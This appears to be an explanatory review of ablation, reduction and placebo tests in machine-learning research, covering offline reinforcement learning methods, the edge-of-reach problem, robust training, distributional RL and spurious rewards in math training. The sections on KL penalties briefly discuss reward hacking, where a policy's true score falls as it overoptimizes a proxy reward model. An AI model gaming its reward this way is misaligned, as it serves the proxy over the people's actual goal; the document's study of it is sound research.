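In *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) tested changes both by adding them to the parent method, TD3+BC, and by removing them from their own method, ReBRAC. ReBRAC adds several design choices from recent papers to TD3+BC. It also penalizes straying from the recorded actions in both the actor's objective and the critic's target, with a separate weight for each. The table gives average scores.

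| Change | Tasks | Added to TD3+BC | Put back into ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | All | 58.3 to 60.2 | 38.0 to 72.2 |
| Third hidden layer | All | 58.3 to 61.9 | 61.9 to 72.2 |
| Larger batches | Locomotion | 71.8 to 14.4 | 75.9 to 80.6 |
| Discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.99 | Mazes | 27.9 to 17.5 | 21.0 to 75.3 |

The starting scores for TD3+BC use a tuned penalty weight. They are lower with the original weight (52.2 overall, 63.4 on locomotion and 18.5 on mazes), but every score still changes in the same direction.

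Layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range, appears to improve TD3+BC only slightly but to be essential to ReBRAC. Larger batches severely hurt TD3+BC's performance but help ReBRAC. One likely reason is that Tarasov and colleagues raised the learning rate along with the batch size, and that TD3+BC's critic diverges at the higher rate without layer normalization. The higher discount factor either doesn't help TD3+BC or makes it worse, but it adds 54 points to ReBRAC's score.

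ReBRAC's average was 72.2 with both penalties, 11.4 without the actor's penalty, and 71.5 without the critic's. Using one shared weight for both penalties gave 71.6. With four seeds, differences as small as the last two could easily be chance. ReBRAC took the actor's penalty from its parent, TD3+BC, and added the critic's penalty, which contributes almost nothing on average.

The drops in score from removing each component also can't be treated as shares of the total score. Removing layer normalization lowers the score by 34 points, the third layer by 10, the actor's penalty by 61 and the critic's penalty by 1. These drops add up to 106 points, but the full method scores 72.

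Tarasov and colleagues also did the reduction check. They ran their program with every change off and TD3+BC's original settings, to show that the gain did not come from a different implementation. This version scored 18.5 on the mazes, while the average in Fujimoto and Gu's paper is 27.3. The match is poor, perhaps because the two papers used different versions of the datasets. But ReBRAC scored 75.3, so a gap of about 9 points cannot explain much of its lead.

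Adding changes to the parent suits a researcher who wants to improve it with little extra work, while removing changes from the new method suits one who wants to simplify it. To divide up a gain, a researcher can use the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each change's effect over every order in which the changes could be added. In the example with two changes, the deeper network adds 1 point if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, an average of 6.5. The learning rate averages 5.5, and the two averages add up to the full gain of 12 points. This method takes many training runs, because five changes already give 32 combinations, each of which needs several seeds. Treating changes that belong together, such as batch size and learning rate, as one change reduces the number of runs.

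### One program for many methods

*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) deals with unlisted changes by putting many methods into one program, Unifloral. Each method is a choice of numbers and switches for the critic's target, the actor's objective and the networks. Unifloral also covers methods that lower rewards where a learned model of the environment is uncertain.

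In such a program, a parent and its successor share all their code, and anyone can read off the differences. For example, SAC-N is SAC with a large ensemble of critics, and EDAC adds a term that makes the critics differ from one another. In Unifloral, their rows differ in the weight of that term, which is zero for SAC-N, and in the range of ensemble sizes. Setting the weight to zero and using the same number of critics turns EDAC into SAC-N exactly.

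The rows for TD3+BC and ReBRAC differ in twelve places. One is layer normalization in the actor, although Tarasov and colleagues describe it only for the critic. Either the original code included a change that the paper left out, or Unifloral's version added one. A side-by-side list makes such discrepancies easy to spot.

Jackson and colleagues' programs are also much faster, training TD3+BC in about 3 minutes, compared with 43 in a popular earlier library on the same hardware. Testing every combination of four changes with five seeds each takes 80 runs, or about 4 hours of computing instead of 57. This makes it practical to average each change's effect over all the orders in which the changes could be added.

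The other half of their work concerns tuning. Offline reinforcement learning is meant to work without trial and error on the real task, yet many papers report scores after tuning on that task, with no limit on the number of trials. Jackson and colleagues define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each setting, the same for every dataset. They draw settings at random from the range, train 20 policies and record many test episodes for each. They then simulate a user who has eight of these policies and can run a limited number of test episodes. After each episode, a standard rule picks the next policy to test, favouring those that have scored well or had few tests. The method's score is the true average score of the policy that looks best when the episodes run out. Repeating the simulation 500 times gives a curve of performance against the number of test episodes.

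No method did well on all nine datasets. ReBRAC was the best for at least one tuning budget on five of them, and IQL on four. A method can therefore beat its parent at one budget and lose to it at another, so a claim of improvement should state the budget.

More testing sometimes made the choice worse. Jackson and colleagues traced this to "distractor" policies, which have a lower average than the best policies but occasionally score higher. Suppose one policy always scores 80, and three others score 100 or 20 with equal chance. With one episode each, there is a 7 in 8 chance that at least one of the three scores 100 and is chosen, although their true average is 60. With just one such policy, the chance would be 1 in 2.

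The shared program also makes it easier to identify what caused a new method's gains. Jackson and colleagues changed only the settings, not the code, to replace ReBRAC's imitation term with IQL's, which gives more weight to recorded actions that turned out better than expected. The new method, TD3-AWR, outperformed ReBRAC at every budget on six of the nine datasets and did worse at every budget on one. Since everything else stayed the same, the gain comes from the new term or from the extra setting it adds to the search.

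Unifloral's shared settings do not include CQL. Jackson and colleagues wrote a separate program for it but left it out of the shared settings, saying that its "substandard performance does not justify its complexity". They state that their programs match earlier ones, and for ReBRAC this is roughly true. On expert data for the three locomotion robots, their ReBRAC scored 106, 108 and 112, against 106, 100 and 112 in the original paper. But their CQL scored 3, 1 and 2 on the same data, where Tarasov and colleagues cite 97, 107 and 109. The poor results may therefore come from Jackson and colleagues' version of CQL, and someone should trace that gap before dropping the method.

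## Model-based offline reinforcement learning: failure with a perfect model

CQL and TD3+BC learn only from recorded steps. Model-based methods also use the recordings to train a model of the environment, where the agent can try unrecorded actions. The model may be wrong, so most of these methods add a penalty for uncertain predictions. In 2024, researchers at Oxford tested the trivial case for such a penalty, a perfect model, and most of the scores collapsed.

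### Three penalties for uncertain predictions

The usual parent method is model-based policy optimization (MBPO). On recorded data it works as follows:

1. Train several neural networks to predict the next state and reward.
2. Pick recorded states at random and let the current policy act in the model for $k$ steps from each.
3. Train an actor and a critic, usually those of SAC, on a mixture of generated and recorded steps, then return to step 2.

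The number of steps $k$ is usually between 1 and 5, because small prediction errors add up over a long sequence.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtracted a penalty from each reward, giving $r-\lambda u$. In their program, $u$ is the largest standard deviation that any of the networks predicts. Their theory assumes that $u$ is at least as large as the model's true error, and guarantees that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

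$$\eta(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\max_\pi\big\{\eta(\pi)-2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big\}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the true expected return, and $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted total of $u$ that policy $\pi$ collects in the model. Yu and colleagues point out that the learned policy is therefore optimal when the model is perfect and $u=0$.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead moves the sequence to a halting state, with a large negative reward at every step, where the networks disagree by more than a threshold. Kidambi and colleagues expected better models to "directly translate into improvements for offline RL". MOBILE, a later method, computes the critic's target with each network and penalizes the spread of the results.

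All three penalties are zero when the model is perfect and the environment is deterministic, as with the simulated robots in the usual benchmark. In an environment with random transitions, MOPO's penalty would stay positive, because even a perfect model would predict a range of next states.

Yu and colleagues also ran MBPO, which has no penalty. MOPO averaged 36.7 over 12 datasets, compared with 23.5 for MBPO, and did better on 11 of the 12. These results are good evidence that the penalty helped, but they don't show whether it helped by guarding against model errors.

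### Replacing the learned model with the true one

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the learned model with the simulator itself and kept the rest of the procedure. The table gives average scores over six seeds, on the usual scale where an expert scores about 100. "Medium" data come from a half-trained policy, "mixed" data from the whole training history of such a policy, and "medium-expert" data from a half-trained policy and an expert. The last two columns show RAVL, the paper's proposed fix.

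| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
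| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

MOBILE's average fell from 96.7 to 38.5. On HalfCheetah mixed, the true model made almost no difference. The score for HalfCheetah medium may be a misprint, since the paper reports a 7% drop, which would give a score of 69.4.

MOBILE's scores with the learned model match the published scores to the last digit, so Sims and colleagues probably quoted them. Part of each gap could then come from a difference between programs, as with CQL. But they also tested MOPO on Walker2d medium-expert by gradually blending the true outcomes into its learned model's predictions. MOPO failed there too as the model became more accurate, even though they tuned the penalty weight.

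With every penalty set to zero, these methods become MBPO, as their formulas imply, so in one sense they pass the reduction check. But they do not match the parent assumed in the theory. Yu and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the agent trains in the model until it finds the best policy, as an online learner would in the real environment. The program instead trains on sequences of a few steps, and this is the only difference that remains when the model is perfect.

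If a team replaced a working system's model with a better one and kept the other settings, the system could get worse. The test may be artificial, since nobody with a perfect model would stop after five steps, but people who work with recorded data rarely know how accurate their model is, and the blended test produced the failure with the usual short sequences.

Researchers can use the same kind of substitution wherever they have a perfect version of the faulty part. For example, Coste and colleagues could replace all five members of their ensemble with copies of the large reward model that supplied their preference labels. The variance penalty would then be zero, and training should keep improving the large model's score. If it didn't, something other than reward errors would be causing the failure.

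### States whose values nothing corrects

An example with a row of rooms (A, B, C and so on) shows how short sequences cause the failure. At each step the agent can stay or move one room to the right. Staying in A gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. With $\gamma=0.9$, the best plan is to stay in A forever, for a total discounted reward of 10. The recordings contain only room A, and each generated sequence has two steps.

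1. The longest trip is from A to B to C. It gives the critic two examples, one that starts in A and one that starts in B.
2. The critic updates the value of moving from A using its estimate for B, and the value of moving from B using its estimate for C.
3. No example starts in C, because every sequence that reaches C ends there. The estimate for C therefore stays at whatever the untrained network happened to produce, say 20. Its true value is 0.
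4. Moving from B to C now appears to be worth $0.9\times20=18$, and moving from A to B appears to be worth $0.9\times18=16.2$. This is more than 10, so the policy leaves A and earns nothing.

An online learner would continue from C, earn 0 and lower the estimate. Here, generating more sequences doesn't help, because none of them continues past C. Sims and colleagues call C an *edge-of-reach state*, meaning that some policy can reach it on the last step of a sequence but none can reach it earlier. If the recordings also contained B, some sequences would pass through C and correct its value, but D would then be an edge-of-reach state.

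Their formal definition has a small gap because it requires that no policy reach the state at steps 1 to $k-1$ but leaves out step 0, where the sequence starts. With one-step sequences, it would count every state that a sequence reaches, even a recorded state whose value the critic does update.

A wrong estimate at the edge can also grow. The critic is a single network, so raising its estimate for B tends to raise its estimate for C. Suppose the estimate for C is always 1.2 times the estimate for B. Each update then multiplies the estimate for B by $0.9\times1.2=1.08$, and 300 updates turn an estimate of 1 into about 10 billion. On the robot tasks, the critic's estimates passed $10^{10}$ when Sims and colleagues trained without a penalty.

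### Testing the explanation

Errors in the learned model could in principle also inflate the values, by making predicted rewards too high. Sims and colleagues therefore compared the model's rewards with the true ones. On one Hopper dataset, the average reward per step was 2.37 in the model and 2.44 in reality, and on one Walker2d dataset it was 3.96 in both. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 4 at every step adds up to 400, while values of $10^{10}$ would need rewards of about $10^8$ per step.

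The more direct test used a point moving on a plane, where each action is added to the position. The agent trained with the exact rules of motion, on sequences of 10 steps instead of full episodes of 30. Its performance improved for about 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to move toward positions that it had never sampled, and after about 160 rounds it reached edge-of-reach states and its performance collapsed. The final policy moved toward an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the reward.

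Sims and colleagues then repeated the training but inserted the correct values only at edge-of-reach states. These made up 0.4% of the states in training, yet correcting their values was enough for the agent to learn the task. Since nothing else changed, this is strong evidence that the false values caused the collapse. The test needs the correct values in advance, so it is practical only in a simple environment, and the evidence for the robots is less direct.

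### Reach-aware value learning

Reach-aware value learning (RAVL) drops the penalty on uncertain predictions and makes the critic's values pessimistic instead. It trains $N$ critics and gives all of them the target

$$r+\gamma\,\min_{i=1,\dots,N}Q_i\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

Critics with different random starting weights tend to give similar values except at the edge, where no data correct them. Taking the minimum therefore lowers the estimates mainly there. If ten critics gave room C values from $-20$ to 20, the target for moving to C would be $-18$ instead of 18, and the agent would stay in A.

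SAC already takes the minimum of two critics' estimates. RAVL uses 10 critics on every dataset but one, where it uses 30, and adds EDAC's term for keeping the critics different from one another. Setting the number of critics, $N$, to 2 and the weight of that term to 0 recovers the procedure that failed.

With the true model, RAVL averaged 96.0 on the nine datasets in the table, slightly more than its 93.8 with the learned model. Sims and colleagues tried up to four weights for EDAC's term in these runs, while the failed procedure had no penalty left to tune. This extra tuning might explain a few points, but not the difference between 6.1 and 107.2 on Hopper medium-expert.

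RAVL's scores with learned models are less impressive. It averaged 77.3 over 12 datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 76.0 for EDAC, which uses no model of the environment.

### Why the old penalties had worked

According to Sims and colleagues, the old penalties helped because predictions are usually less certain far from the recorded data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. Penalizing uncertain predictions discourages the agent from reaching those states, although the penalty was designed to guard against model errors. The penalty shrinks as the model improves, but the edge-of-reach states remain.

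On three datasets, the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's critics was 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27. These correlations are modest, so the penalty is at best a rough guide to where the edge is. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the original explanation, presenting the penalties of MOPO and MOReL purely as protection against model errors.

Model errors can still matter. The benchmark's learned models were accurate over short sequences, which left little for the penalties to correct. With a less accurate model, both problems could occur together. Sims and colleagues saw signs of this on tasks where the agent sees only images, because RAVL worked better there with a penalty on uncertain predictions than without one.

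The result may also not extend to MOReL. Sims and colleagues argue that all the penalized methods become the same procedure when the model is perfect, so if one fails, they all do. This is true only if the methods also use sequences of the same length. MOReL plans up to 500 steps ahead, and at $\gamma=0.99$ an error at step 500 is discounted to less than 1% of its original size. MOReL might therefore do well with a perfect model, but Sims and colleagues did not run it separately.

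### Long sequences without a penalty

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) presents NEUBAY, a method that first appeared in December 2025. NEUBAY removes the penalty and lengthens the sequences. It trains 128 models and keeps the 100 that predict held-out data best. For each sequence it picks one of these at random, and it trains a policy with memory to do well on average across the 100 models. A sequence stops when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. Most sequences run for dozens or hundreds of steps.

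The argument for long sequences is an extension of Sims and colleagues' analysis. If the critic's estimate at the end of an $H$-step sequence is wrong by $\epsilon$, and its other updates are wrong by at most $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_H$, counting backwards from the end, the error at the start is at most

$$\gamma^H\epsilon+\sum_{j=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-j}\,\delta_j .$$

A longer sequence shrinks the first term but gives prediction errors more time to build up. Ni and colleagues tested several fixed lengths with $\lambda=0$. The second column of the table gives $\gamma^H$ for $\gamma=0.99$, and the third gives the average score over the 12 locomotion datasets.

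| Length of sequences | Weight of the final error | Average | Walker2d medium | Hopper medium-expert | HalfCheetah mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 97% | 14.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 10 steps | 90% | 24.8 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 54.9 |
| 256 steps | 8% | 70.6 | 60.2 | 115.8 | 73.1 |
| Until the models disagree | varies | 80.1 | 106.4 | 114.8 | 72.1 |

NEUBAY's average of 80.1 is about the same as MOBILE's, and the best penalized method in Ni and colleagues' comparison reached 83.6. So a penalty isn't necessary for good results on this benchmark. When they cut the sequences short, the critic's estimates rose far above the returns the policies earned, as Sims and colleagues' explanation predicts.

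However, this support is indirect, because all the experiments used learned models and none of them corrected only the values at the edge of reach. Longer sequences reduce the influence of any error in the final estimate, whether or not the final state is at the edge of reach. The short runs also kept settings that Ni and colleagues had tuned for long ones. The score on HalfCheetah mixed fell to 4.0 with three steps, although that dataset had not caused a failure in Sims and colleagues' test with the true model, so length can't be the only factor.

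NEUBAY also keeps some pessimism by training ten critics and using the lower estimate of a randomly chosen pair. Replacing them with ordinary SAC lowered the average from 80.1 to 70.3. Cutting sequences short at a much lower level of disagreement lowered it to 22.5, even with the ten critics, so sequence length mattered much more.

Adding a penalty back to NEUBAY gives some idea of what the penalty does when the sequences are long. The average score barely changed with a small penalty (79.8 at $\lambda=0.04$ and 80.4 at $\lambda=0.2$) and fell to 57.4 at $\lambda=5$. But on Hopper medium, setting $\lambda=0.2$ raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The penalty may have protected the agent from real model errors there, as intended, because that dataset covers only a narrow range of behaviour.

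Ni and colleagues also describe ADM-v2, a method from the same period that plans for the full length of an episode, up to 1,000 steps. It benefits most from long sequences when the penalty is strong, but very long ones can lower its scores when the penalty is light. This fits a trade-off in which short sequences leave false values at the edge and long ones accumulate model errors. Running the failed procedure in the true simulator with sequences of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 steps would isolate the effect of length, since no model error could build up.

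## Testing whether the addition does anything when it is on

A program whose addition never has any effect also passes the reduction check. Suppose a programmer computes the variance penalty correctly but forgets to subtract it from the reward. The program still matches its parent at $\lambda=0$, when the reward models agree, and over any number of training runs. To find the mistake, a test must use a case where the addition should change the result. In the opening example, $\lambda=0.5$ should lower answer A's score from 3 to 1 and make answer B win. If A still scores 3, the program isn't subtracting the penalty.

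This companion test needs a prediction of how the results should differ and data that contain the error the method guards against. For whole training runs, researchers can reuse the margin and the interval for the difference from the equivalence test, but the interval now has to lie entirely beyond the margin.

Correct code can fail this test too. For several well-known methods, there are proofs that the addition cannot change the result under certain conditions.

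### Robust classifiers that match ordinary ones

Distributionally robust training prepares a classifier for test data that differ from the training data. It minimizes the loss under the worst weighting of the training examples within a divergence $\delta$ of equal weights. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that if the loss is the error rate, the same classifier minimizes both the robust and ordinary objectives.

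Each example then counts as 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. The opponent gains nothing by treating two wrong answers differently, so it can give every wrong answer the same weight $r_1$ and every right answer the same weight $r_0$. If $p$ is the ordinary error rate, the weights must satisfy $p\,r_1+(1-p)\,r_0=1$. For the chi-squared divergence they must also satisfy $p(r_1-1)^2+(1-p)(r_0-1)^2\le\delta$. Solving for the largest $r_1$ gives a worst-case error rate of

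$$p\,r_1=p+\sqrt{\delta\,p(1-p)} .$$

With $\delta=0.5$, ordinary error rates of 10% and 20% become worst-case rates of 31% and 48%. The worst-case rate depends only on the ordinary rate $p$ and rises with $p$ until the worst-case rate reaches 100%, so the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error.

In practice, training uses a smoother loss, and robust and ordinary training then give different classifiers. Hu and colleagues showed that robust training acts like ordinary training with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers. On all eight of their datasets, the robust classifier had a higher ordinary error than the ordinarily trained one, for example 30.8% against 25.2% on satellite images. By their theorem, its worst-case error was also higher, even though robust training is meant to reduce that error. A researcher who checked only whether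 the two methods differed would have missed that the robust one was worse.

The proof relies on the opponent being able to reweight each example separately, so Hu and colleagues proposed a version in which the opponent can reweight only whole groups, such as classes. Suppose there are two equal groups and $\delta$ is still 0.5. A classifier that misclassifies 10% of each group has a worst-case error of 10%. One that misclassifies 2% of one group and 18% of the other has the same ordinary error but a worst-case error of 15.7%. On a letter-recognition task, the group version cut the worst-case error from 36.6% to 22.5% but raised the ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3%.

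### Reweighting that wears off during training

Reweighting can also lose its effect when a model is large enough to fit all its training data. Suppose the correct outputs for two examples are 1 and 3. A model that can give only one number for both will output 2 if the examples have equal weights, and 1.2 if the first has nine times the weight of the second. A model that can fit both exactly will reach a loss of zero by outputting 1 and 3, whatever the weights.

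A large model usually has many perfect fits to choose from, and the weights might still influence which one training finds. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that in linear models they do not. (ERM, empirical risk minimization, is the technical name for ordinary training.) With a squared loss, a learning rate $\eta$ and a weight $q_i$ on example $i$, each step of gradient descent changes the parameters $\theta$ to

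$$\theta-\eta\sum_i q_i\,(\theta\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i .$$

Every step adds multiples of the training inputs $x_i$, so the total change is a combination of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the labels, so training ends at the same parameters whatever the weights, although the weights affect the path it takes. For example, suppose the inputs are $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$, with labels 1 and 3. Starting from zero, training ends at $\theta=(1,2,0)$ whether the weights are equal or 99 to 1.

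The result covers fixed weights and robust methods that keep updating them, provided the weights settle at positive values and the learning rate is small. Zhai and colleagues extended it to very wide neural networks. They also trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits. Ordinary training, fixed reweighting and a robust method all converged to the same parameters. Adding a weak penalty on large parameters didn't change this. A strong penalty made the methods converge to different parameters, but the model then no longer fitted its training data.

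A reweighting method can therefore have a different gradient from its parent on a saved batch and still produce the same final model. A training error near zero is a warning sign of this. Stopping early helps on some easy tasks, but Zhai and colleagues note that it has not been enough in realistic applications. Their proof doesn't cover examples with a weight of exactly zero, because the model no longer has to fit them.

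### Learning the whole distribution of returns

An ordinary value function estimates the average return of an action. *Distributional* reinforcement learning estimates the probability of each possible return, and its first algorithm, C51, greatly improved scores on many Atari games in 2017. In *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019) looked for the source of the improvement by giving both kinds of learner identical experience.

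If the learner stores a separate estimate for every state and action, learning the distribution of returns instead of only the average does not change how it acts. Suppose it predicts a return of 0 or 10 with equal chance, for an average of 5, and a new observation suggests 10 or 20 with equal chance, for an average of 15. With a step size of 0.1, the updated distribution is nine parts old and one part new, which puts 45% on 0, 50% on 10 and 5% on 20. Its average is 6, the same as an ordinary learner gets from $0.9\times5+0.1\times15$. The same argument applies to every later update, so two learners that start with equal averages and use them to choose actions will always act alike.

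Practical algorithms keep only a fixed grid of possible returns, but the match still holds if the grid is wide enough. For example, a return of 3.4 becomes a 60% probability on 3 and a 40% probability on 4, which has the same average.

Lyle and colleagues confirmed that the two learners performed identically with the same seed on a grid of 144 squares. They also proved that the learners match for linear models whose updates act on cumulative probabilities, but the match can fail if the updates act on individual probabilities or the model is nonlinear. On two simple control tasks, the ordinary learner was faster with linear models, while C51 generally did better with neural networks. A companion test on a small table would have made the addition look useless, so the test has to use the setting where the designers claim a benefit.

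The equivalence also assumes that the agent chooses actions by their average return. An agent that avoids any action with a 5% chance of disaster uses information that the average doesn't contain. Learning this extra information may add little difficulty. Jin, Peng and colleagues (2025) proved in *Accelerated Distributional Temporal Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that with linear models, learning the full distribution is no harder than learning its average.

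### A KL penalty that acts like early stopping

Sometimes an addition does change the result, but a simpler change to the parent would do the same. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As a policy learned to please a smaller model, its gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

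$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, for example, the score peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4 and falls back to zero when the divergence is about 55.

Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not change this curve. The penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on it, much as stopping training early would. The penalty can still be useful, but the fair comparison is with an unpenalized run stopped at the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on their settings.

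*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) suggests that the curve can move. It compares a constant KL penalty with one that weakens over time, and with a method that periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one. The weakening penalty beat the constant one, and resetting the reference beat both. In theory, the weakening penalty and the resets have the same optimum at each stage, so the path training takes must matter too.

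The usual KL penalty may have almost no effect when training on mathematics problems with checkable answers. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without it. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests whether the penalty keeps a model's reasoning legible to the version it started from. The penalty did not help at the default weight of 0.001. At 0.1, the reasoning became more predictable to the starting version, but the trained model's performance fell by more than five points. A paper that lists a KL penalty among its safeguards should therefore show that the penalty has an effect at the weight used.

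### Ordinary training on new domains

Domain generalization methods try to make a classifier work on a kind of data it has not seen, such as drawings after training on photographs. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of these methods with ordinary training on seven datasets. The study tried 20 random settings per method for each test domain and repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total. With settings chosen on data from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, the best method 67.2% and a distributionally robust method 65.5%.

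Their ordinary training also beat the best published results by 0.8 to 2 points on the four datasets they compared. They suspected that the larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning were responsible, and noted that other methods might improve with the same changes.

An addition did seem to matter on one dataset, though the average doesn't show it. In Colored MNIST, a digit's colour helps predict its label, but the relationship changes between domains. Invariant risk minimization, a method that looks for features with the same relationship to the label in every domain, scored 70.2% there, compared with 58.5% for ordinary training. But the researchers had chosen the settings using data from the test domain. When they used only the training domains, invariant risk minimization scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. So the addition can work, but the researchers needed data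 from the test domain to find settings at which it did.

Later studies mostly support the 2020 result. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits it with turning the field's attention to rigorous evaluation. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), no alternative training objective significantly beat ordinary training overall. The largest gain, 0.8 points, came from ERM++, an improved version of ordinary training.

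Some methods can do better than ordinary training, however. *DGSAM* (2025) reports a score of 50.0% on wildlife photographs for SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps. The same table gives two scores for ordinary training, 46.1% and 47.8%, so the gain is between 2 and 4 points. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes a setting where training one classifier on the pooled data is provably not the best choice, and where a method that is given each input's domain can do better.

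### Placebo tests

Even if a method beats its parent where it should, the stated reason may be wrong. For example, a penalty on disagreement between reward models might help only because it makes the rewards smaller. A *placebo test* checks for this by replacing the addition's signal with noise of the same size and leaving everything else unchanged.

| Addition | Possible placebo |
|---|---|
| Variance penalty on rewards | Shuffle the variances among the answers to each prompt |
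| Separate flip probability for each pair | Shuffle the probabilities among the pairs |
| Robust training over groups | Assign examples to random groups of the same sizes |
| Penalty on uncertain model predictions | Shuffle the penalties among the generated steps |

Shuffling the variances keeps the average penalty the same but breaks its link to the answers that the reward models disagree about.

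The comparison also needs runs with the addition off. Suppose the scores are 64 with the penalty off, 68 with the placebo and 70 with the real penalty. Then any penalty of that size gives 4 points, and the information in the variances gives another 2. But if the scores are 64, 58 and 65, the noise lowers the score by 6 points, so the real penalty beats the placebo by 7 points while improving on the parent by only 1.

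### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the check with a coin toss, and this placebo did surprisingly well. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, initially solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems.

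| Training reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Answers that match a wrong label | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Anyone who tested a new reward only on this Qwen model could have reported a 20-point gain from a signal that contained no information. The same rewards usually failed on Llama and OLMo models. Shao and colleagues also reran two published methods that need few or no correct labels. Both worked on Qwen models but often gave no gain on others.

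In the off setting, no answer received a reward, so every advantage was zero and the model stayed the same, as expected. But when each answer had a one in a thousand chance of a reward, the gains were similar to those from rewarding answers by coin toss, though training moved at a different speed. Testing only the off setting would not have revealed these gains.

### Why random rewards might help

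Random rewards should cancel out, because they are as likely to favour one answer as another. Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping prevents this by favouring, on average, tokens that were already likely. With a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, a token that starts with a probability of 1% gets no further upward push once it passes 1.2%, while downward pushes continue. A token that starts at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%, so its upward pushes never stop.

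Training would then strengthen the model's existing habits. One habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is to write Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Before training, its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. Unless the answers with code also became more accurate, this increase can explain at most about half of the 21.4-point gain, since using code in every answer would raise the score by only 11.5 points.

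*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that clipping supplies a useful signal, arguing that under random rewards it mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. This explanation also fits Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, where rewards other than the true one changed scores by between $-0.4$ and 4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the effect to memorized answers that training makes easier to reach.

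The baseline may also have been too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat format sharply reduces the Qwen base models' scores, so some of the gain may come from adapting to the format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post from the coin-toss team, reported that an irrelevant prompt improved the MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also criticize the low baselines in several papers of this kind. The parent method therefore needs to be run with its best prompt as well as its best learning rate.

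Newer experiments show that leaked tests cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found such gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They also compared two versions of an OLMo model, one from the end of its general pretraining and one from soon after it began training on more selective data. They trained both on the same answers, written by the earlier version, with the same random rewards. The later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6, so the effect depends on the model being trained and not only on the answers or the rewards.

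The instruction in the prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

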